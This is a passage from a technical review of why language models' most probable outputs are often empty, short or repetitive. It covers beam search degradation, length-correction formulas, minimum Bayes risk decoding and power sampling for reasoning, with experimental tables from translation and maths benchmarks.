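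They also explain why some language pairs have far more empty outputs than others. Uncertainty about a translation's length, and not just its wording, evidently makes empty outputs more probable. With label smoothing, the rate was only 3% for Japanese–Chinese, where the length of the source sentence is a better guide to the length of the translation. To test the explanation, they removed English–German training pairs with unusual lengths. Without label smoothing, the rate of empty outputs fell from 42.5% with all the data to 20% when they kept only the most common 75% of translation lengths for each source length, and to 1% when they kept the most common 50%.

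### Too much probability on early endings

An empty output is the most extreme case of stopping too early. *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling* (Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho, 2021) also covers outputs that stop partway through. For each position in a human translation, it compares the model's probability of stopping there with its probability of producing the rest of the translation. The oversmoothing rate is the share of positions where stopping is more probable, and it ranged from 34% to 56% in the translation systems tested.

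A high rate does not prove that a model has made a mistake, since even the toy model from earlier, which is perfect by construction, would fail this test at the first position.

Kulikov and colleagues found stronger evidence when they added a training penalty for early endings that were more probable than the rest of the translation. The oversmoothing rate fell from 34% to 3% in the best case, and from 56% to 17% in another system. The models still predicted human translations about as well as before, so fitting the data did not require such high probabilities for early endings.

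This also helps explain why ordinary training doesn't fix the problem. Suppose a model gives the empty output a probability of 1 in 10,000. If training moved all of that probability to good first tokens, the log-likelihood of a human translation would rise by only about 0.0001. An error this small barely affects the training objective, but it can be enough to make the empty output the most probable one.

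With the penalty, very wide beams hurt translation quality less than before, but they still produced worse translations than narrow beams. Overly probable early endings therefore can't be the only problem with high-scoring outputs.

### Changing how much the input reveals

Comparisons between tasks such as translation and grammar correction suggest that bad modes are more common in tasks with many good outputs. But these tasks also differ in their data and the length of their outputs. In *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, Riley and Chiang (2022) avoided this difficulty by varying the amount of source text in a single translation task. They trained separate models on no source text, the first 10% of each source sentence, the first 20%, and so on up to the full sentence, always with the complete English translation as the target. Less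 source text allows more possible translations, while the network and the English text stay the same.

They tested German–English and Chinese–English models, with beams of up to 20, and removed training pairs in which the translation was identical to the source. As the input got shorter, two problems grew worse:

- **Length.** With the full source sentence, beam search produced slightly short translations. With only a small part of it, wide beams produced very short ones, while greedy decoding produced text that was too long.
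- **Repetition.** With the full sentence, the translations repeated words about as much as human translations did. With 10% of the sentence, they often repeated the same phrase over and over.

Random samples had neither problem. Their lengths were close to those of human translations, and they contained no more repetition, however little of the source the model had seen. The models had therefore learned the right overall lengths, and only their most probable outputs had these problems, as the distractor argument predicts. Riley and Chiang had removed the exact copies, so the short outputs also show that copied sentences are not needed to cause the length problem.

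Riley and Chiang also found that label smoothing had almost no effect on length or repetition in beam search, although it spreads probability over more outputs and so should have made the problems worse. They conclude that the spread of probability can't be the whole explanation and that some other effect of a less informative input must also contribute.

This seems to contradict Shi and colleagues, who found that label smoothing increased the number of empty outputs. Beam width may explain the difference. Shi and colleagues used 512 partial outputs, while Riley and Chiang used at most 20, which is often too few to keep an empty output in the beam. In Murray and Chiang's example, the empty translation initially ranked 622nd. Riley and Chiang also mention an earlier study that found that label smoothing affected the length of the mode.

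Riley and Chiang suggest that their models may make too little use of context, which would make the bad modes at least partly a fault of the models. They compare them with a unigram model, which gives each word the same probability at every position. Suppose "the" is the most probable token, at 5%, and the end-of-sequence token has a probability of 4%. The most probable output is empty, because adding any word lowers the probability of the sequence. Greedy decoding repeats "the" forever, and random samples are incoherent. A model that made too little use of context would show the same failures in a milder form, and they would get worse as the input provided less information.

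### Generalising to new inputs

Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, proposes a reason why models would mix up contexts. A training set usually has only one translation of each sentence, and a model that only memorised these translations would be useless for new sentences. To generalise, the network has to treat different contexts as similar and combine what it has learned from them. For instance, it might pool the words that follow "He painted the old" and "He repaired the old". Some of the contexts it combines will not really be alike, so words that suit one will get some probability in the other. Over a whole sentence, these small errors can spread the probability thinly across many outputs and make a bad one the most probable.

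The end-of-sequence results fit this idea well. A shared end token allows what the model learns about the ends of sentences to affect the beginning, and separate tokens prevent this. But Eikema presents the idea as a hypothesis and did not test it experimentally. The idea also does not predict which bad output will be most probable, and Eikema notes that a model can spread its probability widely and still have a good mode.

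Eikema also discusses a very different explanation, by Clara Meister and colleagues, that bad modes are a natural property of human language. People rarely write the most predictable text, so a faithful model should give human-like text a middling probability. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about current models, whose most probable text tends to be flat and repetitive. Eikema objects that grammar correction models have good modes, so human language doesn't make bad modes inevitable. Unusual text also isn't necessarily bad. In the example of the misspelled stories, the mode is a very unusual output but better than nearly every sample.

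### What a better model would fix

Developers can train a model without label smoothing. The effect of the shared end-of-sequence token should shrink as a model learns to tell the start of an output from the end, and separate tokens or a penalty on early endings can reduce it sooner. Label bias in models that read the whole input should disappear with enough data and capacity. So should errors from confusing different contexts, although no finite model will be completely free of them.

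Copied sentences are a different problem, because a better model would reproduce the training data more accurately, including its mistakes. When copies were rare, Ott and colleagues' models produced exact copies less often than they appeared in the training data and made up the difference with partial copies. A more accurate model would produce more exact copies, but it would also give more probability to each good translation, so its most probable output could be either more or less likely to be a copy. Cleaning the training data is a more reliable solution.

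Neither solution is likely to be enough for open-ended tasks. If a request has 2^100 good answers of similar probability, a bad answer needs a probability of only about 10^−30 to be the mode. No one can clean a dataset to that standard, and no amount of ordinary training data could teach a model to distinguish a probability of 10^−30 from zero. This is much less of a problem when there are few good answers. In grammar correction, for instance, the mode has about 40% of the total probability on average, so a bad correction would need more than that to replace it.

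The evidence therefore supports a combined explanation, in which many good outputs share the probability, and either noise or a small model error can then make a bad output the most probable. In the translation models of 2018 to 2021, model error seems to have been the main source of empty outputs, because they appeared even when the training data contained none. Checking this on the largest current models would be difficult. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that finding the exact most probable output is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

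## Why better search gives worse text, and what length penalties repair

If a model's most probable output is bad, a better search for probable outputs should produce worse text. Translation researchers saw this before anyone had found a model's most probable outputs. When they widened the beam, so that beam search kept more partial outputs at each step, the translations became more probable but often worse.

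### Wider beams and worse translations

Before neural networks, translation systems built sentences from tables of phrases and often kept hundreds of partial translations during search. Widening this beam brought diminishing gains but rarely reduced quality. In neural systems for eight language pairs, however, Koehn and Knowles (2017) found in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* that quality almost always peaked at some beam width and then declined. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. They attributed the decline mainly to shorter translations.

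Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, found the same pattern in summaries and image captions. The table gives BLEU scores for translation and captioning. For summarisation, it gives ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with one written by a person. A beam width of 1 is greedy decoding.

| Task | Width 1 | 3 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 250 |
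|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 25.3 | 26.0 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 23.1 | 21.4 |
| English–French translation | 40.2 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 40.5 | 38.6 | 35.0 |
| Summarisation | 33.6 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 33.7 | 33.2 |
| Image captioning | 29.7 | 32.4 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 29.8 |

In translation, the widest beam did much worse than greedy decoding, which doesn't search. Summary scores fell about one point from their peak, and caption scores lost nearly all of their gain from a beam of 3.

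Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, explain why wider beams produce shorter translations. A wider beam keeps less probable continuations, so it encounters the end-of-sequence token earlier and collects more short candidates, which tend to have higher scores. Older phrase-based systems also scored short translations higher, but they stopped only after covering the whole source sentence, whereas a neural system can stop at any point.

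BLEU makes the damage look larger than it would on some other measures, because it multiplies the score of short output by a brevity penalty:

```
brevity penalty = exp(1 − 1/r)    when r, the length relative to the human translation, is below 1
```

In a Russian–English system that Murray and Chiang tested, widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 reduced BLEU from 24.9 to 3.7 and shrank the output to 31% of the length of the human translations. At that length, BLEU's brevity penalty multiplies the score by about 0.11, enough to account for the whole drop. The remaining words matched the human translations at least as well as before, but most of the content was missing. METEOR also fell, from 30.9 to 12.8.

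Only a minority of translations get worse when the beam is widened. *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Curse and Search Errors with Model Errors* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared beam widths of 5 and 100 on 3,004 English sentences translated into German. The wider beam left the BLEU score of 1,968 sentences unchanged, raised it for 506 and lowered it for 530, but overall BLEU fell from 28.9 to 27.4. Quality tended to fall when the wider beam found a much more probable translation, and was about as likely to rise as to fall when the new translation was only slightly more probable.

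### How search errors hid model errors

A narrow beam usually drops the empty output at the first step, before the longer translations have fallen below its score. In the toy model from earlier, with its 4,092 good texts and one empty output, the empty output has a probability of 0.001. Fewer than 1,000 partial outputs of any one length can be more probable than that, so a beam of 1,000 is certain to keep it. By the last token, every good text has fallen to 0.000244, and the search returns the empty output. With the same model, a beam of 5 drops the empty output at the first step if at least five first tokens have a probability above 0.001. This is a search error, but it gives a better result because the search then returns a good text.

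Real systems behave similarly. In Russian–English translation, 37.3% of outputs were empty with a beam width of 1,000. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that translation systems of this kind need "just the right amount of beam search errors". *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019) likewise describes search errors and model errors as partly cancelling out. A developer who picks the beam width with the best test score is in effect choosing how many search errors to allow.

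Exact search can still give worse translations than beam search when a model fits its data much more closely. He, Sun and colleagues trained models without label smoothing or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. These models correctly predicted about 95% of the tokens in their training data. On 2,000 sentences from that data, exact search scored 52.5 BLEU for English–German and a beam of 5 scored 53.8, even though exact search's translations had to be at least a quarter as long as the source.

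Most human translations were also less probable than the beam search output, even though the models had trained on them. In one German–English example, the beam search output ended with "of the countries concerned" and the human translation with "in the countries concerned". The two were otherwise identical, but the model gave the first about 90 times the probability of the second.

### What beam search favours

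Narrow beams have other effects besides keeping translations long. Cohen and Beck studied what they call search discrepancies, which are steps where the output contains a token other than the most probable one. The size of a discrepancy is the difference in log-probability between the two tokens. For example, after the French word "comment", their example model gives "vas" a log-probability of −0.69, "est" −0.92 and "venu" −2.99. Choosing "est" is therefore a discrepancy of 0.23, and choosing "venu" a discrepancy of 2.30.

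Some discrepancies improve translations. Of the 386 English–German translations that began with a discrepancy at a beam width of 5, 200 scored better than the greedy translation and 169 scored worse. Wider beams added many more early discrepancies, mostly in translations that had become worse. These added discrepancies also tended to be large. The typical bad output began with a very improbable token and continued with very probable ones.

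Copied source sentences and empty outputs can both result from a large discrepancy, which is the choice of a token much less probable than the best one at that step. In an empty output, the discrepancy is the only token, the end-of-sequence token. Cohen and Beck changed the search to reject tokens that were too far below the best one, either in log-probability or in rank. With either limit, wide beams no longer reduced quality.

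Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, express the same preference as a formula. They use surprisal, which is the negative log-probability of a token. In the simplest case, the output should maximise

```
log p(y | x)  −  λ · sum over steps of (surprisal of the chosen token − lowest surprisal available)²
```

The solution is the mode when λ is zero and becomes exactly the greedy decoding output as λ grows without limit. A similar formula for sets of outputs gives beam search. Squaring makes the penalty for one large departure from the best token much larger than the penalty for several small ones.

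Meister and colleagues connect this to uniform information density, a psycholinguistic theory that speakers prefer sentences that spread information evenly, without sudden peaks of surprise. They tested this by adding penalties for uneven surprisal to an English–French translation system. On 1,000 sentences, ordinary beam search fell from 36.4 BLEU at a width of 5 to 14.7 at a width of 500. With the penalties, it scored between 36.0 and 36.4 BLEU at a width of 500. Dividing each candidate's score by its length instead gave 35.1 BLEU.

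The results support avoiding very surprising tokens more clearly than they support keeping surprisal even. The penalty in the formula above is bound to do well at high settings because it reproduces greedy decoding. Two other penalties that measure evenness directly, one through the variance of surprisal and one through the differences in surprisal between neighbouring tokens, did worst of those tested. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because these two do not also penalise high surprisal.

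### Beam search in large language models

Papers on machine translation still list wide beams as a known problem, for example *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026). Evidence from large language models is more limited. In *Salute the Classic*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024) revisited Koehn and Knowles's six challenges using Llama 2 models they had trained to translate German into English, and concluded that the beam search problem may not apply to large language models.

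The experiment by Pang and colleagues can't settle this, because it tested only one beam width. A beam of 5 scored 41.6 BLEU, and sampling at a low temperature of 0.1 scored 39.2. On COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, the gap was only 0.4 points (83.9 to 83.5). But the older neural systems also did well with a beam of 5. They got worse with wider beams, which this experiment didn't include.

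In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (March 2026), Dalal, Hallak and colleagues tested beam search at several widths on 5,975 reasoning questions in ten subjects, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their search worked on whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. At a width of 4, each of four partial solutions produced four possible next steps, and the search kept the best four of the 16 results.

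They compared two ways of scoring partial solutions. One was the average log-likelihood (also called negative log-perplexity) of the question and all the steps so far. The other was a process reward model, a separate model trained to judge whether a reasoning step is correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Average log-likelihood, width 1 | Width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Width 4 |
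|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Search guided by average log-likelihood produced no meaningful gain for any model at any width, while the same search guided by the process reward model added 3.4 to 8.9 points. Wider search was therefore useful when the score guiding it was good enough. The evidence that likelihood failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm, because the results at width 4 were noisy. Llama's result of 54.3, for example, has a standard error of 3.4 points.

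Dalal and colleagues explain the difference as overestimation. Suppose that each score is the true quality of a candidate plus random noise, and that one candidate is correct while the other n − 1 are equally wrong. The more wrong candidates there are, the higher the luckiest of them will score. On average, its lead over a typical wrong candidate is about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), where σ is the size of the noise. Once this exceeds the real difference in quality, Δ, more candidates are likely to do harm. The largest useful number is

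```
n = 1 + exp( Δ² / 2σ² )
```

If the difference in quality is half the size of the noise, this gives about two candidates, so search is useless. If the difference is 2.33 times the noise, this gives 16 candidates, enough for a beam of 4.

In Mistral's biology answers, for example, the scores of the top two candidates differed by less than 0.1 in 44.3% of 2,770 selections. In one case, the search rejected the path to the correct answer because it scored 0.009 lower than a path to a wrong answer.

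The formula is harder to test than the table suggests because neither Δ nor σ is directly observable, so the claim that likelihood is the noisier score rests largely on the results that the theory is meant to explain. Random noise is also a poor description of the scoring errors in translation, where empty outputs and copies repeatedly get high scores. The experiment used small models and widths of no more than 4, because one run at width 4 on a single subject took about a week on one processor. Still, average log-likelihood already corrects for length, and using it did not make the extra search worthwhile.

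### Formulas that correct for length

Translation developers have long added corrections to keep beam search from choosing short outputs. In the formulas below, S is the sequence log-likelihood, n is the number of tokens, and L is the output length predicted from the source sentence.

| Correction | Corrected score | Set by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | S / n | nothing |
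| GNMT penalty | S / ((5 + n) / 6)^a | a |
| Reward per word | S + γn | γ |
| Bounded reward | S + γ · min(n, L) | γ |
| BP-Norm | S / n + min(0, 1 − L/n) | nothing |

Average log-likelihood, also called length normalisation, is the most common because it needs no tuning. The GNMT penalty takes its name from Google's neural translation system of 2016. With a at 0 it has no effect, and with a at 1 it ranks outputs almost as the average does, except when they are very short. (Google's system also had a penalty for leaving source words untranslated.)

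The per-word reward adds a fixed amount γ for each token, so any token with a log-probability above −γ raises the score. At γ = 0.7, these are the tokens with a probability above about 50%.

The last two formulas use length prediction. Yang and colleagues trained a small network to predict the ratio of translation length to source length from the encoded source sentence. Their bounded reward gives no credit for tokens beyond the predicted length. BP-Norm adds the logarithm of BLEU's brevity penalty to the average log-probability per token, using the predicted length in place of the human translation's length.

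Murray and Chiang found a quick way to set the reward per word. Their program translates about 1,000 sentences, compares the lengths with those of human translations, and adjusts γ:

```
new γ = old γ + 0.2 · (human length − output length)
```

The procedure raises γ if the translations are too short and lowers it if they are too long, without checking whether they are correct.

### How well the corrections work

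In Murray and Chiang's tests, the corrections removed most of the damage from wide beams. The table shows BLEU for the Russian–English system and, in brackets, the length of its output relative to the human translations.

| Correction | Width 10 | Width 100 | Width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 (0.90) | 23.3 (0.84) | 3.7 (0.31) |
| Average log-likelihood | 26.2 (0.96) | 26.3 (0.96) | 25.3 (1.02) |
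| Reward per word | 26.5 (0.98) | 26.5 (0.98) | 25.7 (1.02) |

Both corrections also improved translations at a width of 10, where the output had been 10% too short. They helped less where length was not a problem. An English–French system already produced slightly long translations, and both corrections lowered its best BLEU score by about half a point, although its METEOR score rose a little.

Murray and Chiang argue that short output and the decline with wide beams are essentially the same problem. Their results largely support this, but even with length correction, scores fell by nearly a point at a beam width of 1,000. Koehn and Knowles found that averaging log-probability over output length improved peak quality in five of the eight language pairs and moved the best width to between 30 and 50 in nearly all of them, but quality still dropped at wider beams.

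The best reward varied widely. At a beam width of 10, it was 1.20 for French–English and 0.353 for English–French, although the two systems had the same design and training data. For Russian–English, it fell from 0.716 at a width of 10 to 0.562 at 1,000. When Murray and Chiang varied the reward between 0 and 1.2 at a width of 50, BLEU for German–English changed by more than 5 points. A reward tuned for one system may therefore be wrong for another, or for the same system with a different beam width.

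Predicting the length for each sentence worked better than averaging in Yang and colleagues' Chinese–English tests. These are their results with beams of about 40:

| Correction | BLEU | Relative length |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | 34.3 | 0.88 |
| Average, with a better stopping rule | 35.1 | 0.91 |
| GNMT penalty, a = 0.3 | 34.4 | 0.88 |
| Bounded reward, predicted length | 36.1 | 0.97 |
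| BP-Norm, predicted length | 36.2 | 0.99 |

The stopping rule matters because an output's average can rise as it gets longer, so a search that stops at the first good finished candidate may miss a longer one with a better average. Even with a stopping rule that avoids this, averaging left the translations 9% too short, and the methods that predicted length scored about a point higher.

### Exact search with a length correction

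Beam search results do not show whether a correction has fixed the score or search errors still obscure its faults. Stahlberg and Byrne checked this by searching for the output with the highest average log-likelihood.

Exact search usually relies on the total score only falling as tokens are added. An average can rise, so the search needs a separate bound for each possible length. Suppose beam search finds a translation of 20 tokens with a total of −10, or −0.5 per token. To have a better average, an output of 5 tokens must total more than −2.5. The empty output must score above −0.5, which requires a probability of more than about 61%. Empty translations almost never have such a high probability, so averaging almost always rules them out.

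The results cover the same 48.3% of test sentences as the earlier experiments with fixed lengths. Relative length is in brackets.

| Search method | BLEU with the plain score | BLEU with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 10 | 37.0 (1.00) | 36.3 (1.03) |
| Beam search, width 30 | 36.7 (0.98) | 36.3 (1.04) |
| Exact search | 27.2 (0.74) | 36.4 (1.03) |

The correction raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, close to the 37.0 of plain beam search. It also made beam width almost irrelevant, so the averaged score no longer depended on search errors to give good results.

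Much of the remaining gap of 0.6 may simply come from length, though Stahlberg and Byrne take it as a sign that averaging does not fix the underlying fault in the model. The translations chosen by average score were 3% too long, and exact search with the plain score also reached 37.0 when it had to match the length of the beam search output. This suggests the average was slightly wrong about length but not much worse at choosing words.

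This test was also an easy one for the average, because the search covered only a limited range of lengths, for example up to 1.2 times the length of the source sentence. It could not have selected a very long, repetitive output, however good that output's average was.

### Three candidates and five scores

The toy model shows what can happen without such a limit. Suppose it can also produce a 200-token text that repeats one phrase throughout. Repetition is easy to predict, so the tokens have an average log-probability of −0.1. The whole text has a log-likelihood of −20, or a probability of about two in a billion, so it would almost never appear in a sample. The highest score in each column is in bold.

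| Candidate | Tokens | Sum | Average | Reward, γ = 0.05 | Reward, γ = 0.1 | GNMT, a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | **−6.9** | −6.9 | **−6.9** | −6.8 | −6.9 |
| Good text | 12 | −8.3 | −0.69 | −7.7 | −7.1 | **−6.4** |
| Repetition | 200 | −20.0 | **−0.1** | −10.0 | **0.0** | −8.3 |

When we average the token log-probabilities instead of summing them, the repetition ranks first rather than the empty output. Averaging replaces a bias towards short outputs with a bias towards long strings of predictable tokens, which becomes a practical problem when a model trains on the average.

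No reward per token ranks the good text first. The good text has 11 more tokens than the empty output and a total log-probability 1.4 lower, so it scores higher than the empty output only if the reward exceeds 0.128 per token. But the repetition has 188 more tokens than the good text and a total only 11.7 lower, so it scores higher than the good text at any reward above 0.062. As the reward rises, the top-ranked output changes directly from the empty output to the repetition.

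The GNMT penalty works here because its effect grows less than proportionally with length. The good text beats the empty output when a is above about 0.18, and beats the repetition when a is below about 0.35. This range depends on the competing outputs. If the repeated tokens had an average log-probability of −0.06 instead of −0.1, no value of a would rank the good text first.

A bounded reward does better if the predicted length is right. With L = 12, the repetition gets no more reward than the good text, and any γ above 0.128 ranks the outputs correctly. BP-Norm still ranks the repetition first because it penalises only outputs that are too short, so it needs a length limit to exclude the repetition.

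A length correction relies on an assumption about how long good outputs are, or about how quickly their scores fall with length. Developers tune it on examples, either by comparing output lengths with reference lengths, as Murray and Chiang did, or by choosing the setting with the best BLEU. This works reasonably well in translation because the source sentence is a good guide to the length of the translation. The right length is much harder to predict from a request such as "write a story".

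Even with a perfect length prediction, length penalties can't correct a bad output that is as long as a good one but more probable. All the formulas above use only the total score and the length, so they rank the more probable of two equally long outputs higher. Suppose the toy model copies its source sentence 1% of the time, and the copy also has 12 tokens. The first token lowers the copy's score by about 4.6 and the rest lower it by almost nothing, so its total is about −4.6, against −8.3 for a good text. The average, the GNMT penalty, the rewards and BP-Norm all rank the copy above every good text. They also rank repeated text above good text when it has the right length and a higher total.

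Meister and colleagues tested a penalty on squared surprisal, among others. It can separate the copy from the good text because it depends on how an output's surprisal is spread across its tokens. The copy's one very surprising token adds 21 to its penalty, while the good text's 12 tokens add less than 6 in total if its surprisal is spread evenly among them. But repeated text whose tokens are all fairly predictable also has a low penalty, so a loop of the right length could still rank first.

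## When a more probable answer is a better one

Likelihood can be a good guide to quality except at the extreme, where a model's most probable output may be empty or repetitive. Beam search translations, for example, were better than random samples in Eikema and Aziz's tests. Since 2025, researchers have applied the same idea to maths, science and programming questions by sampling in a way that favours answers already probable under the model. In some tests this raised accuracy about as much as reinforcement learning did.

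### Ratings and agreement

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2021), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate machine-written text at many levels of likelihood. The ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell, a pattern they called the likelihood trap. Over most of the range, a higher likelihood means fewer odd word choices. Low-entropy distractors could explain the fall at the highest likelihoods.

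Eikema and Aziz had already proposed a way around the trap in 2020. Minimum Bayes risk decoding draws a set of samples and chooses the candidate that agrees best with them on average:

```
score of candidate h  =  average of agreement(h, y) over the samples y
```

Suppose a translation model produces four samples: "A bomb killed four people", "The bomb killed four people", "A bomb killed four" and an empty output. The agreement between two texts is the number of words they share divided by the length of the longer one, and any text agrees fully with itself. Each sample's score is its average agreement with all four samples, which is 0.65 for the first, 0.60 for the second and third, and 0.25 for the empty output. The empty output scores lowest even if it is the model's most probable output, because it shares no words with the other samples. Eikema and Aziz found that choosing the sample with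 the highest score was competitive with beam search, so the translation models had learned more than their most probable outputs showed.

For a maths question, agreement can simply mean having the same final answer. Minimum Bayes risk decoding then becomes a majority vote.

### Sharpening whole answers

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, kept closer to likelihood itself. They sampled from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete output to a power α and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

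```
power probability of y  =  p(y)^α / Z        where Z is the sum of p(y)^α over all outputs
```

When α is 1, this is the model's own distribution. When α is 4, an output that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. As α grows without limit, all the probability moves to the most probable output.

Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but it does so one token at a time and rescales at every step, which can give very different results. For example, suppose a model writes two tokens, starting with A 44% of the time and B 56%. C always follows A, while C and D are equally likely after B.

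| Output | Model | Power distribution, α = 2 | Temperature 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C | 44% | 55% | 38% |
| B C | 28% | 22% | 31% |
| B D | 28% | 22% | 31% |

The power distribution makes the most probable output more common, while the lower temperature makes it rarer because it favours B, the more probable first token, regardless of how B's probability splits later. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which can miss the most probable output. Karan and Du argue that the power distribution suits reasoning because it favours tokens that lead to a few very probable continuations over tokens that lead to many less probable ones.

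### The Metropolis–Hastings sampler

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, since it is a sum over every possible output. Karan and Du therefore used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two probabilities, so that Z cancels. Their version writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. Generate the next block at a temperature of 1/α.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, keep everything before it, and regenerate the rest.
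3. Accept the new text with the probability given below, and otherwise keep the old one.
4. Make ten such attempts, then move on to the next block.

```
probability of accepting  =  min( 1,  [p(new) / p(old)]^α  ·  q(old) / q(new) )
```

Here q is the probability that low-temperature generation would produce the regenerated part. Dividing by it prevents the procedure from favouring probable tokens twice. With enough attempts, the samples follow the power distribution exactly. Ten attempts per block give a practical approximation. On maths problems, the procedure generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

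Karan and Du compared it with versions of the models trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on maths problems with known answers. The tests were MATH500 (competition maths), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). The table shows the percentage of correct answers with α at 4.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
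|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

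For the Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning on maths and did better on programming, which the reinforcement learning had not covered. The largest win, 73.2 against 13.4, is weak evidence for power sampling, because that reinforcement learning run had made the model worse at programming. Low temperature alone also accounts for much of the improvement. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it produced 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained.

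Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison on five models in a follow-up with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling*, averaging at least eight runs per test. Karan and Du's sampler beat low-temperature sampling by 2.2 to 5.1 points on MATH500 and by 2.1 to 4.0 on HumanEval. Its advantage largely disappeared on GPQA, where the differences ranged from −0.7 to +1.2.

Zhou and colleagues also changed where the sampler revises an answer. Random positions mostly fall in the middle of routine calculation, so they chose positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the new sampler found more probable answers, and accuracy rose from 73.1% to 79.0%. For Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, which could be chance. The larger gain contrasts with translation, where a better search for probable outputs had made the results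 worse.

### How much sharpening is best

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, worked out exactly when a higher exponent helps. Let P be the chance that a sample from the power distribution answers a given question correctly. A small increase in α multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that depends on whether its sequence log-likelihood is above or below the mean. Adding up the changes for the correct outputs gives

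```
rate of change of P with α  =  P · (1 − P) · (C − W)
```

where C and W are the mean sequence log-likelihoods of correct and wrong outputs under the current power distribution. Sharpening therefore helps as long as correct outputs have the higher mean. At very high exponents, only the single most probable correct output and the single most probable wrong one matter.

Accuracy on a question can rise at first and then fall. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 5% to each of ten correct outputs, 0.4% to each of 100 wrong ones, and 10% to one other wrong output.

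| Exponent α | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 50% | 68% | 55% | 38% | 4% |

Mild sharpening removes the many improbable mistakes. Stronger sharpening then moves the probability to the one probable mistake.

Accuracy varies much more smoothly with the exponent when it is averaged over a whole test than on individual questions. Karan and Du found the best accuracy on MATH500 at an exponent of α = 4, with little change beyond 2, and Zhou and colleagues also found a nearly flat curve beyond 2. But when Xiao and colleagues plotted accuracy for individual MATH500 questions, it peaked at an exponent of 16 on one question, reached 100% at 2 on another, and peaked in between on others. Across 20 questions, accuracy averaged 17 percentage points lower with the exponent fixed at 4 than with the best exponent for each question, and 13 points lower with it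 fixed at 2.

They then adjusted the exponent α for each question, raising it when answers that agreed with each other also had higher likelihoods. This method scored 81.4% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 74.8% for a fixed exponent. The comparison favors the new method because it took a majority vote over up to 12 samples.

The best exponent also depends on the model and the task. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling*, tested Power-SMC, a faster power sampler. For MATH500, they set its exponent to 4 with Qwen3-4B, 2 with Qwen3-8B and 1.5 with a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For GPQA, they set it between 1.01 and 1.25.

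Long answers are probably one reason the exponents are so small. Two chains of reasoning with thousands of tokens can easily differ by 400 in sequence log-likelihood. An exponent of 1.005 then changes their relative probability by a factor of exp(0.005 × 400), or about seven. The same exponent would barely change the relative probability of two one-line answers.

Models already trained with reinforcement learning seem to gain less from power sampling. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, power sampling with a fixed exponent raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 36.2% to 42.4%, but raised the reinforcement-trained version's score only from 49.2% to 49.4%. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same method lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MATH500 from 83.9% to 82.2%, but raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 48.1% to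 53.5%. With the newer Qwen3.5-9B, power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling on most of the paper's tests.

They attribute part of the problem to samplers that get stuck on a plausible but wrong line of reasoning. Their method runs several samplers at different exponents and lets them swap answers, so that a good answer found with mild sharpening can move to a sampler with strong sharpening. With this method, Qwen3-8B scored 88.0% on MATH500 and 58.4% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 85.6% and 54.9% for a single sampler using the same amount of computation.

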